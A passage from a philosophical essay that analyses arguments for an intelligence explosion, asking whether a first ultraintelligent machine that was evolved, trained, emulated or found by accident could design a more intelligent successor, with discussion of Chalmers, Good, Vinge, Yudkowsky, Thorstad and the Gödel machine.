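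A defender might answer that one AI+ that strongly wants to create greater ones is enough. Chalmers thinks this may be right if that machine is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it. He is less sure that governments would stop it. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent the creation of AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first.

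### Faster computers

The speed explosion, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, does not need a machine more intelligent than its maker. Suppose engineers of human ability double the speed of processors every two years. Human-level AIs then take over the work and run on the processors they design. Each doubling halves the time they need for the next, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that period. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the growth before then.

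This argument does not depend on who designed the AI's mind. An AI that evolved, or was copied from a brain, could make processors faster if it was as good as human engineers and ran on hardware that it could improve. Human designers matter only as evidence, because they have kept making processors faster, which is a reason to think that a human-level AI could too.

The time per doubling halves only if every part of the work speeds up together. Suppose the first two-year cycle consists of 18 months of thinking and 6 months of manufacturing, and only the thinking gets faster. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and never less than 6. Speed still rises exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

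More speed is also not the same as more intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Chalmers is more hopeful about human minds. He thinks a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. Both could be right, because an argument about speed depends on how much the mind could achieve with more time. If a machine could never design its superior, however long it worked, running it faster would only make it reach its limit sooner.

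Chalmers also combines the speed explosion with the intelligence explosion. If each machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, an infinite number of generations fit into four years. The first ten generations take almost all of that time and raise intelligence to only about 2.6 times its starting level. A hundredfold increase requires another 39, which together take less than a day and a half. But the machines' speed does not explain why each can create a more intelligent successor, so the argument for an intelligence explosion still needs a premise about origin, or something to replace it.

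### Vinge's routes and accelerating change

Vinge, a science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might together do the same. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human mind.

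People would clearly design the machine only on the first route, and perhaps not even there. Vinge expected the decisive event to surprise the researchers, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters". On the second route, people design the computers and the connections, but the intelligence of the whole could arise without anyone planning it. The third and fourth routes begin with a human mind, which Vinge counts as an advantage because the hardest problems of development are already solved. He thinks improving people may be much easier than building an AI from nothing.

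Vinge nevertheless expects a runaway on every route. He argues that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and he sees no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities. He reasons that superhuman minds would improve on ours much as ours improved on those of animals. Animals adapt to problems little faster than natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

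The analogy supports the claim about speed better than the claim about successors. Humans do think faster than natural selection works, but that does not show that they can create something more intelligent than themselves. A network that woke up might solve scientific problems quickly without being able to produce a better network. Vinge describes a future without a singularity, in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. His argument does not require humans to design the first superhuman mind, but it does require that mind to be able to do this design work.

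Other arguments begin with the history of technology rather than a particular machine. Vinge quotes a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil connects the two. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he writes that technological evolution "emerges smoothly" from the biological evolution that created a species capable of technology. An evolutionary process can create greater intelligence than existed before it without a designer.

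But Kurzweil expects the process to go into "hyper drive" in the next stage, once we can understand human intelligence by reverse-engineering it and can extend its methods on computers. His explanation of why the trend will continue therefore relies on human researchers, even though the trend itself doesn't need a human designer.

Without such an explanation, a trend is weak evidence about the distant future. Thorstad describes a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the 2019 United Nations projections he cites show the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

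A trend may also be too slow. The economist Robin Hanson replied to Chalmers that human IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, and that this rise, together with cultural development, would eventually lead to superintelligence without an explosion. Chalmers calculates that scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which is at best the level of AI+. He sees little reason to expect cultural development to close the gap to AI++ within centuries.

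### Research that speeds itself up

More recent arguments concern the research that people and machines do to improve AI. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating this research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software while computing hardware stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden simulate that feedback loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their main parameters are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to software research (r), how far software is from its limits, and how quickly returns diminish as more researchers work in parallel.

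In a simplified version, let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and suppose that software twice as capable does research twice as fast. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is one half, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows down. The loop therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

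Like the models that Ord studies, these equations contain no designer, but they assume that the system can do the research that improves systems of its own kind. If people developed those systems, their past results also provide evidence about r, so human design again serves as evidence that further improvement is possible. If a machine had appeared by accident and nobody knew how to make another, we could learn little from the history of human software research about how quickly anyone, including the machine, could improve it.

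Thorstad mainly objects to the growth that such arguments require. He says the singularity hypothesis predicts sustained, accelerating growth until machines exceed us by perhaps as much as we exceed mice, and that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He criticises, for example, a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

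Chalmers's induction requires less than this, because growth need not accelerate and he allows centuries for the whole path to AI++. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. But Chalmers also expects the last stage, from AI+ to AI++, to take only decades. If intelligence must increase a hundredfold in thirty years during that stage, it must grow by about 17% a year. This is far slower than Bostrom's model predicts, but still very fast growth to sustain for thirty years.

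Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He says artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it is "a feature of problems, not agents".

That may be true without preventing an explosion. In the simplified model, ideas get harder to find at every step, but when r is 2, the machines' research speeds up more than enough to compensate. Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how large the difference could be. He cites an estimate that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, there were about 21 doublings, and each needed roughly 14% more effort than the last. If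 researchers' output had also doubled each time, they would easily have kept ahead of the rising difficulty.

Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on another of his objections, that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites work on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research output also rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of computing power, difficulty that grew by 14% per doubling would eventually overtake it.

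But whether progress looks linear again depends on the scale. Thorstad measures progress in chess and Go by Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in the stronger player's favour. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how much research a machine can do, which is what the feedback loop depends on.

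His remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine tenths of a process become almost instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom. A software explosion would avoid some of these limits because it does not need new chips, but software has limits too, so Davidson and Houlden include them. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits and sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to them. His view leaves room for AI++ but does not show that any series of machines could reach it.

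The table shows what each argument assumes about the first designer, and what else it needs for growth to continue.

| Argument | Assumption about the first designer | What growth then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's induction | A less intelligent human or machine created the first AI+ | Each machine can exceed its creator's best by at least δ |
| Chalmers's argument from an ability G | Humans can create a system that exceeds them in G | Capacity to create G rises in proportion to G in systems downstream from humans |
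| Proportionality for all systems | Humans can design a machine more intelligent than themselves; the first ultraintelligent machine may have any origin | The thesis holds for every more intelligent system |
| Speed explosion | None about the AI's mind | The AI can improve its own hardware as well as human engineers can, and all the work speeds up |
| Vinge's routes | Technology produces the first superhuman mind, perhaps by accident | Superhuman minds can create more intelligent ones |
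| Accelerating change | None for the trend; Kurzweil expects people to reverse-engineer human intelligence | The trend continues |
| Research feedback | None in the equations | AI can do the research that improves its own kind of system, with r above 1 in the simplified model |

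## What if the machine was evolved, trained, copied from a brain or produced by accident?

Chalmers lists four ways people might first produce human-level AI: direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation. People would plainly design the machine's mind only in direct programming, which is the one method he doubts will succeed. The premise that humans design the machine is therefore less secure for the other three.

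A machine that was evolved, trained, copied from a brain or produced by accident may still have had a designer less capable than itself. If it did, the derivation works as before. If it didn't, the argument needs another way to show that the machine can design one more capable than itself.

### Humans as an undesigned intelligence

Evolution produced human intelligence, and on the usual biological account nobody designed it. So we can't infer from our origin that we can design something more intelligent than ourselves. Chalmers calls the possibility that more intelligent systems could exist but humans can't create them "failure of takeoff".

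He thinks this unlikely, for reasons that don't depend on who made us. One is that the brain seems to be a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and the simulation would be an AI. Another is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. If either argument works, humans can design, or at least produce, something as intelligent as themselves, but getting beyond that level takes a further argument.

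The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may have evolved only a very few times in the universe. Anyone who wonders about this must live where it did evolve, so our own existence is little evidence of how hard it is to evolve. They accepted that their objection wouldn't undercut evidence that intelligence evolved separately in other animals, such as octopuses. Chalmers agreed, but he took the worry seriously enough to make the argument from evolution secondary to the one from emulation.

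Good cites in passing an estimate that a whale's brain, also undesigned, has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" A whale that surpassed us at everything except engineering would not meet his definition, and its evolutionary history would give us no reason to think it could design a better whale.

### Extendible methods

A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers argues that an extendible method will produce the first AI, that people will soon be able to extend the method, and that the extended method will produce AI+. The second and third claims follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first.

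Some methods of producing intelligence are not extendible. People produce human-level intelligence by having children, but, as Chalmers points out, having better sex does not make the children more intelligent. Emulation has a similar limit. Making a crude brain emulation more accurate might make it more intelligent, but only until it matched the original brain.

He expects the other methods to be extendible. People can improve almost any program they have written, and they can improve a learning or evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer. Emulation is meant to match a particular brain, while learning and evolution select for whatever scores best, which could be more intelligent than any existing brain.

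Chalmers thinks that if emulation came first, it would probably soon lead to an extendible method. People could run emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, or use them to learn how intelligence works. In each case, though, something other than better emulation would produce the AI+.

He gives no measurements to show that learning is extendible, but later experience supports him. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei said that he and some colleagues had noticed in 2019 and 2020 that AI systems got better at every kind of cognitive task when developers trained them with more computation and data, using relatively simple algorithms. This is evidence that people could extend the method further than they had at the time. It is weaker evidence that the method could produce a machine far beyond human level, because it might stop working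 before then.

An extendible method can also take the place of a weaker designer. Suppose some method has produced an ultraintelligent machine U, and people can extend the method to produce something more intelligent than U. Then d(H) > q(U), so if U is a better designer than humans, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, even if nobody designed U. This assumes that producing a machine by training or evolution counts as designing it.

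### Evolution in a computer

Chalmers does not count evolution as creation, but people who run artificial evolution contribute something that nature did not. Their contribution varies widely, and Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, orders the possibilities by how much people specify in advance.

Ways to evolve or train a machine differ in how many assumptions people build in. At one extreme, people write only the basic rules of an artificial world and wait for self-replicating structures to emerge and compete. They can also supply the first replicators but let the rules of reproduction and selection evolve too. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, people fix how a genome describes a program, how programs are scored and how they reproduce, so only the genomes change. Machine learning is at the other extreme, with the most assumptions built in.

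The less people specify, the more computing power they are likely to need, because most of it will produce behaviour of no interest. Hannun adds that it could be hard even to notice that evolution had begun in the artificial world.

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) distinguishes design from evolution more sharply, by where a system's goals come from. It argues that evolved systems ultimately aim to persist, whereas designed systems pursue a goal their creator chose. Evolved computer programs are a less clear case, because they survive by solving problems people have set. The paper counts neural networks as designed, even though learning can give them structures of "impenetrable complexity".

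That division is useful for predicting a machine's goals. Good's argument depends more on whether the people who ran the evolution could reliably produce a machine of that level. If an ordinary evolutionary algorithm produced U every time they ran it, they would be a weaker designer in at least one sense, even though nobody had planned U's mind. But if they had only written a few simple rules and waited, most of the credit would go to the computers.

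Evolving a machine might take a lot of computation. Hannun points out that a child becomes remarkably intelligent in a few years, but only by using a genome that took nearly four billion years to evolve, about a billion times as long. He thinks people should invest more in artificial evolution, but reports that by 2021 it had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning.

### Does training count as design?

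Good himself envisioned a trained machine, a neural network that would learn by reinforcement. He thought an alternative based on a "canonical language" would require people to solve every problem about meaning before building the machine.

He even suggested a rule for the network's learning. Each artificial synapse, or connection between neurons, would have one of a fixed set of strengths. It would have a small chance of moving up one step each time it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of moving down one step if it had gone unused for long enough. People would choose this rule but not the final strength of any synapse.

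In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had already proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that the program would therefore be easy to write.

Present systems fit this description fairly well. In a 2025 essay, Amodei contrasts them with ordinary software, which acts as it does because a person specifically programmed it to. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who says that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei also compares training them to growing a plant. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the learning procedure, and the internal mechanisms emerge during training. Hannun wrote that researchers typically do not know why one neural network architecture is more accurate than another.

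Whether people designed such a system depends on how much understanding design requires. In a demanding sense, designing a machine means working out how its parts will produce its intelligence. In a weaker sense, it means being able to create a machine with that level of intelligence, even by a process one doesn't understand, just as people can breed faster greyhounds without knowing which genes make them fast.

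Training counts as design only in the weaker sense. That is enough for the derivation as long as "design" has the same sense throughout. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can design with understanding only up to level 40, but can train a machine up to level 120. They train M, a level-120 machine that can design with understanding up to level 90. M is a far better designer than people in the demanding sense, but it still can't design a machine of its own level in that sense. To show that M can produce a machine above level 120, we would need to know that M is better than people at training machines.

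Good's definition gives part of the answer, because choosing an architecture and a learning procedure is surely an intellectual activity. But computing power and data are not intellectual activities, and according to Amodei's account of the early results, adding more of both to simple algorithms made systems better. If the designer's choices matter little, an ultraintelligent trainer with the same computers and data might reach 121 where people reached 120. M could then design a machine only slightly better than itself. People's ability to train intelligent machines without understanding them is therefore good evidence that they can make M, but it is also a reason to doubt that a cleverer trainer would do much better.

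The doubt would be smaller if M could find much better algorithms or understand intelligence well enough to stop relying on training. Good's definition does not establish that M could do either, because it is about skill and not results.

Under Alexander's theorem, a designer who knows a machine's code, and knows that the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods, is more intelligent than the machine on Alexander's measure. The people who train a network can read every number in it. The network's size alone doesn't exempt it from the theorem, because, as Alexander (2020) points out in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, a designer can reason about code without running it. But reading the numbers doesn't show them that all the machine's mathematical beliefs are true. Unless they know this, the theorem doesn't rule out a trained machine being more intelligent than its trainers.

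### Comparing designers who have the same computers

If the result depends so much on computing power, that is the main resource we have to hold equal when we compare two designers. Suppose, for illustration, that training produces a machine of level 10 × log₁₀(a × C), where C is the amount of computing and a is the efficiency of the training method. A tenfold increase in either then adds 10 to the level. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the thousandfold increase in computing, which follows Hall's projection for ten years of Moore's law.

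| Designer | Computing, C | Efficiency, a | Level of the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, when they train M | 10¹¹ | 10 | 120 |
| M, with the same computing | 10¹¹ | 100 | 130 |
| M, with a hundredth of the computing | 10⁹ | 100 | 110 |
| People ten years later, with the old method | 10¹⁴ | 10 | 150 |
| People ten years later, with a better method | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 160 |

M, whose level is 120, can train a machine of level 130 if it has as much computing power as people used to make it. With a hundredth of that computing power, M is just as skilled but can train a machine of only level 110, so it seems unable to improve on itself.

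People ten years later can reach 150, which makes them look like better designers than M was. But with their computers, M would reach 160. At this rate, growth in computing adds 3 to the level each year, so M's tenfold advantage in efficiency has the same effect as only about three years and four months of better hardware. Comparing M with people at a different date could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which was the better designer.

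People's methods may improve too. If people discover a method as efficient as M's, they also reach 160 and M loses its advantage. Line 2 of the derivation, d(M) > d(H), is then false until M finds a still better method. A fair comparison should therefore give both designers the same published research as well as the same computers.

Running M also uses some of the computers. If M needs half of them for its own thinking, half are left for training its successor. The successor's level would then be about 127 rather than 130, but still above M's. If M needed more than nine tenths of the computers, the successor would be less intelligent than M.

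This affects Good's reply about the egotistical machine that improves itself by "acquiring new equipment". In the example, ten times as much computing would take the old method from 120 to 130, the same gain that M gets from its better method. A machine that grew this way would become more intelligent, but people with the same equipment could have produced a machine just as good, so its growth would not show that it was a better designer than they were.

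### Copying a brain

Chalmers uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour approximately. I. J. Good thought people might be able to simulate a whole brain for about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. Chalmers says brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI without much theoretical understanding, which could come later from experiments on the emulation. In 2012 he roughly guessed that people would be able to make good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, but might need up to two more centuries for everything else.

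An accurate emulation of a person is only as intelligent as that person, so it isn't ultraintelligent. The case is harder if the original brain is far more intelligent than ours. Suppose one of Good's whales really has a level of 200, and people emulate it. They have produced a machine of level 200, although the most intelligent machine they could train or program has a level of 120.

If copying counted as design, d(H) would be 200 and line 1 of the derivation, d(H) ≥ q(M), would be true of the copy. But line 2 would fail, because the copy's design capacity would be 200, the same as ours, unless it had some other way of making machines. The copy might emulate brains much faster than people can, but the best brain available to emulate would still have a level of 200.

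Counting copying as design also makes it too easy for a machine to match its own level. Any program that could duplicate its own files would have a design capacity at least equal to its intelligence, even E, the undesigned machine in the earlier example, which had a level of 200 but could design nothing above 160. It is better to exclude copying from design capacity. An emulation then has no weaker designer, because evolution produced the original brain and people only copied it.

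Modifying an emulation is different from just copying a brain. If people start with an emulation at level 100 and find changes that raise it to 115, they have made a machine that they could not have got by copying any existing brain. They are then weaker designers than the machine, at least if it is better than they are at making such changes. The comparison is fair only if the machine can start from the same emulation.

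### Accidents and lucky searches

A machine might also be produced by accident. Vinge imagined a large computer network that "woke up", and a random search could happen to find an extraordinary program. People would have caused these results, but that doesn't mean they have the ability to produce such a machine, just as a beginner who hits a hole in one may not be able to hit another.

We can allow for luck by counting only the levels that a designer has at least an even chance of reaching with a given budget. Suppose a search costs a laboratory its whole annual budget and has a one-in-a-million chance of finding U, whose level is 200. The laboratory runs the search once and finds U. Its design capacity with one year's budget is no higher than before, because the next search would almost certainly fail. The laboratory would need about 693,000 searches to have an even chance of success.

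So people have the capacity to produce a machine as intelligent as U if they have 693,000 times the budget. If U is a better designer than they are with that same budget, it can produce a machine more intelligent than itself. The derivation is used correctly here, but the result is of little practical interest because it doesn't show what U could do with an ordinary budget.

The laboratory might also wrongly conclude that the search was easy. If a million laboratories each tried once, with a one-in-a-million chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, and a successful laboratory would have seen only its own result. Shulman and Bostrom object to the argument from evolution in the same way, with planets in place of laboratories.

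There are better ways to find out whether U can improve on itself. People could give it design problems and see how well it does. They could also make small changes to U, or search among similar programs. If some of these turned out to be more intelligent, the lucky find would be the start of an extendible method. This might be harder with an unplanned network, because people might not know which of its features mattered.

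A designer cannot avoid the limit in Alexander's theorem by luck alone. Alexander considers a designer that picks at random among several programs and knows that the result is truthful, but not which program it picked. Since it could have picked any of them, it must know that all of them are truthful. The theorem therefore applies to each program, and the designer is more intelligent than whichever one it picked. On this measure, a lucky search can produce something more intelligent than the searcher only if the searcher lacks some of the knowledge that the theorem assumes.

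### A maker more intelligent than the machine

If something more intelligent made the machine, the machine has a designer, but that designer may not be weaker than the machine. The first ultraintelligent machine could have such a designer only if the designer was not itself an ultraintelligent machine. It might be an alien, for example, or a person with a biologically enhanced brain.

Humans could be in this position themselves. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, using an argument of Bostrom's, suggested that if a singularity is likely, we are probably simulated beings whose creators are superintelligent. Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument, but he disputes Prinz's further claim that our creators would probably destroy us before we became a threat. Even if Prinz is right about our origin, we can't infer from it whether we can design beings more intelligent than ourselves, because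 superintelligent creators could have made us with or without that ability.

A maker's purposes may be better evidence of how well a machine can design other machines than the maker's intelligence is. A maker that wanted a safe assistant might deliberately make it poor at designing machines, while one that wanted help with research would have a reason to make it good at this. Without evidence of the maker's purposes, we would have to test the machine, or show that some weaker designer could have produced an equally intelligent one.

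On Alexander's measure, a maker is normally more intelligent than the machine it makes. His exception is a machine built by two designers who keep parts of its code secret from each other. But if a single earlier machine created both designers, and could work out the code and truthfulness of what they would produce, their joint creation must still be less intelligent than that earlier machine.

### The limit on undesigned machines

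So far, it seems that an undesigned machine might be unable to improve on itself even if human-designed machines could keep improving without limit. Monotonicity rules out this combination if it holds for all systems and those systems have equal resources.

The earlier argument about M and E also applies to any machine U that is more intelligent than humans, whatever its origin. Suppose a series begun by humans eventually passes U's level. Call the first machine above that level Y and its designer X. Then d(X) ≥ q(Y) > q(U). If X is less intelligent than U, then d(U) > d(X) by monotonicity, so U can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

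If X is exactly as intelligent as U, we can't infer from monotonicity which is the better designer. We must then also assume that equally intelligent systems are equally good designers, which gives d(U) = d(X) and the same conclusion.

With this assumption, U can also begin a series that matches the later steps of the one humans began. U can design a machine at least as intelligent as Y. That machine is at least as good a designer as Y, so it can design one at least as intelligent as Y's successor, and so on. If the series humans began has no upper limit, neither does the one U can begin.

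The derivation also works in reverse. If U cannot design its superior, no series that starts below U's level can pass that level. M's successors had an even lower limit of 160, the most E could design, because they were worse designers than E.

This makes it hard to be optimistic about machines that humans design and pessimistic about the rest. Someone who thinks a series begun by humans could reach level 1,000 must accept that every machine between the human level and 1,000 can design a better one, even if it evolved or appeared by accident. If people found a machine at level 200, and thorough testing showed that it could not design a better one even with ample resources, that would be evidence that their own machines would never pass 200 either.

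They might reasonably blame monotonicity instead. An evolved machine could be brilliant at most things and hopeless at engineering, like the imagined whale, and its failure would be weak evidence about other kinds of machines. Monotonicity is more plausible within a single family, such as neural networks that people train by similar methods. If it held only there, the derivation would still apply to a network in that family that someone found by luck, but not to an emulated whale.

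## What if a machine designs its successor from the start?

People could build a machine that fell short of ultraintelligence, and that machine could then design the first ultraintelligent one. Chalmers's condition that the ultraintelligent machine "is itself designed by humans" would then be false, even though people had started the process.

The claim that a machine designs its successor from the start is much weaker than the claim that machines have designed every generation of machines. The stronger claim can't be true if machines have existed for only a finite time. A designer has to exist before the thing it designs, so tracing the designers back leads to a first machine, which no machine designed. Either humans or some other creature designed it, or nobody did. If we count the human brain as a machine, as Chalmers does, the line continues back through the engineers and ends with evolution.

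The derivation uses only the last design step in such a line. Suppose humans designed P₁, P₁ designed P₂, and P₂ designed the ultraintelligent machine U. If U is a better designer than P₂, the weaker-designer condition holds and U can improve on itself. The condition would still hold if P₁ had evolved instead of being designed by humans.

U will normally be a better designer than P₂, but P₂ could be a superb engineer that falls short of ultraintelligence in other ways. U might then be a worse designer than P₂ and unable to design its own superior, like the assistant in the earlier example. P₂ could still continue the explosion by designing further machines.

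d has to measure what a designer can make directly. If indirect design counted, people could design anything that their machines can design, given enough time, because they could build those machines first. No machine of theirs could then be a better designer than they are, and line 2 of the derivation, d(M) > d(H), would always be false. So saying that people designed U indirectly, by designing the machine that started the line, doesn't save the human-designer premise.

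So once U exists, the fact that a machine designed it causes no special difficulty. It is harder to show that a machine below human level could design one superior to itself. It isn't enough that people designed that machine, since people also designed pocket calculators, which can't design anything. The derivation also requires the machine to be a better designer than people are.

### A threshold for improvement

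Chalmers notes that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level". A system far less intelligent than humans could start the process if it could produce something significantly more intelligent than itself, and its successors could do the same. People would then only have to create the right sort of self-improving system, rather than build a human-level AI directly. But he adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that it isn't obvious that any less intelligent system has it.

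A machine below some threshold might be able to design only machines less capable than itself. Suppose, for example, that a machine at level q can design machines up to level q²/50, and that each machine's best design replaces it.

| First machine | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 20.5 | 8.4 |
| 49 | 48 | 46 | 43 |
| 51 | 52 | 54 | 59 |
| 60 | 72 | 104 | 215 |

A machine at the threshold level of 50 can design exactly its equal. Monotonicity holds on both sides of the threshold, since a more intelligent machine is always a better designer, but a machine below 50 can only design a successor less intelligent than itself. In practice, a machine at level 40 would probably not replace itself with a successor at level 32, so progress would stop rather than reverse.

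If the human level is 100, the line that starts at 60 passes it at the third machine, while the line that starts at 51 takes six generations. People could also start with a machine at level 40 and improve it themselves until it passed 50, after which it would no longer need their help.

The result depends entirely on the formula. If machines could design up to 1.1q, any starting level would be enough, so there would be no threshold. If they could design only up to 0.9q, no starting level would be enough.

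In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the uranium pile led to k more on average. The team withdrew a control rod in small steps, and the number of neutrons rose and levelled off after each step until k passed 1. At k = 1.0006, the number doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The counterpart of k in the table is d/q, which equals q/50 and passes 1 at level 50.

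Yudkowsky points out that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would become self-sustaining, whereas nobody understands intelligence well enough to predict the same about AI. He does not use the comparison to argue that intelligence behaves like uranium.

### Where the threshold might be

A machine that starts below human level and becomes more intelligent by improving its own design is commonly called a seed AI. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion, and says Good's condition is sufficient but "far more than necessary". For example, a machine might be very good at computer science but poor at charming people, and only the first ability would help it design a successor.

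His main evidence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. It used brute force, searching through some 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms by an estimate he cites. Computer scientists search much more intelligently but can try far fewer designs, and by 2013 about sixty years of their work had not started an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky sees a wide range of possibilities between natural selection and design by computer scientists. A machine less intelligent than computer scientists could make many more improvements than they can, while searching far more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement to help find the next, whereas natural selection didn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose further mutations.

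Evolution shows that an unintelligent process can produce high intelligence if it searches for long enough, but it doesn't show that a long enough search would be practical for people to run. Yudkowsky himself describes the opposite possibility, in which simple machines are no better at improving themselves than mice would be at modifying mice. He compares this to running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler may speed itself up once, but a second pass applies the same techniques, so it gains little or nothing. If seed AIs were like this, people would have to make the improvements until the machine could do computer science about as well as they can.

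Yudkowsky also suggests an upper limit for the threshold. His example is a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that could explore computer science in more depth and breadth than any earlier designers of AI. He argues that if this machine couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. Like Chalmers, he reasons from the machine's superiority to human designers, but he doesn't require the machine to surpass them at everything. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold is somewhere between an improved compiler and this fast von Neumann, and admits that the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

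Hall put the threshold higher in 2007. He thought the average person might fall just short of being able to improve without limit, but that the scientific community as a whole could. On his view, human-level AIs could not improve without limit until there was a community of them at the level of research scientists.

Hall was responding to researchers who called the idea of an endlessly self-improving machine the "bootstrap fallacy". They had seen decades of learning programs improve for a while and then stall, including Doug Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. Hall replied that these failures were evidence only about systems below the threshold. That is a fair reply, but the programs would also have stalled if there were no threshold, so their failures don't show whether a more capable machine would stall too.

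### Good's plan to start with a lizard

Good's 1962 plan does not require a simple machine to improve itself. The first machine would have the latent intelligence of a small lizard and be "totally unable to play draughts", let alone design anything. The next stages were the latent intelligence of a baby and then of the baby Newton. People would build and educate this artificial Newton, and only then "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design its successor.

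In this plan, people do all the design work from the lizard to Newton. The first machine to act as a designer would therefore have roughly the ability of a human genius, which makes its success much more plausible. But a machine that only equals Newton is not ultraintelligent. If its successor were the first machine to far surpass every human, the premise that humans design the first ultraintelligent machine would be false in Good's own plan, and the artificial Newton would be the last machine that people had to invent.

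The plan depends heavily on enlargement. Good considered that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a much larger head would make us top-heavy. He also reported R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones.

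Yudkowsky's discussion of evolution gives some support to Good's view that the lizard would be the main difficulty. As Shulman and Bostrom's objection implies, the evolution of intelligence may have included an extraordinarily improbable step. Yudkowsky thinks the fifty million years between our mouse-like ancestors and us are probably too short for such a step, but that the gap between spiders and lizards might contain one. He adds that a step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers.

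### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that rewrites its own software, but only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Chalmers mentions it as a theoretical example of a self-improving system that starts below human level. It works as follows:

1. People give the machine a problem solver, which may be quite a poor one, and a program that searches for proofs.
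2. They also give it axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software and whatever they know about its environment. Other axioms define its utility function, a formal measure of success such as the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. While the problem solver works, the searcher runs small programs that write proofs and propose replacements for the machine's software.
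4. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a proposed replacement now would bring higher utility than continuing with the present software.
5. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the switch. The replacement may change any of the software, including the searcher.

The machine can contain a complete description of its own software without circularity, since a program can print its own code.

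Schmidhuber's main theorem concerns the comparison in step 4. Continuing with the present software includes searching for better replacements, so a proof that switching now is better than continuing also proves that switching now is better than waiting for anything the searcher would find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement that prevents a larger one later, at least if its axioms are consistent and correctly describe its situation.

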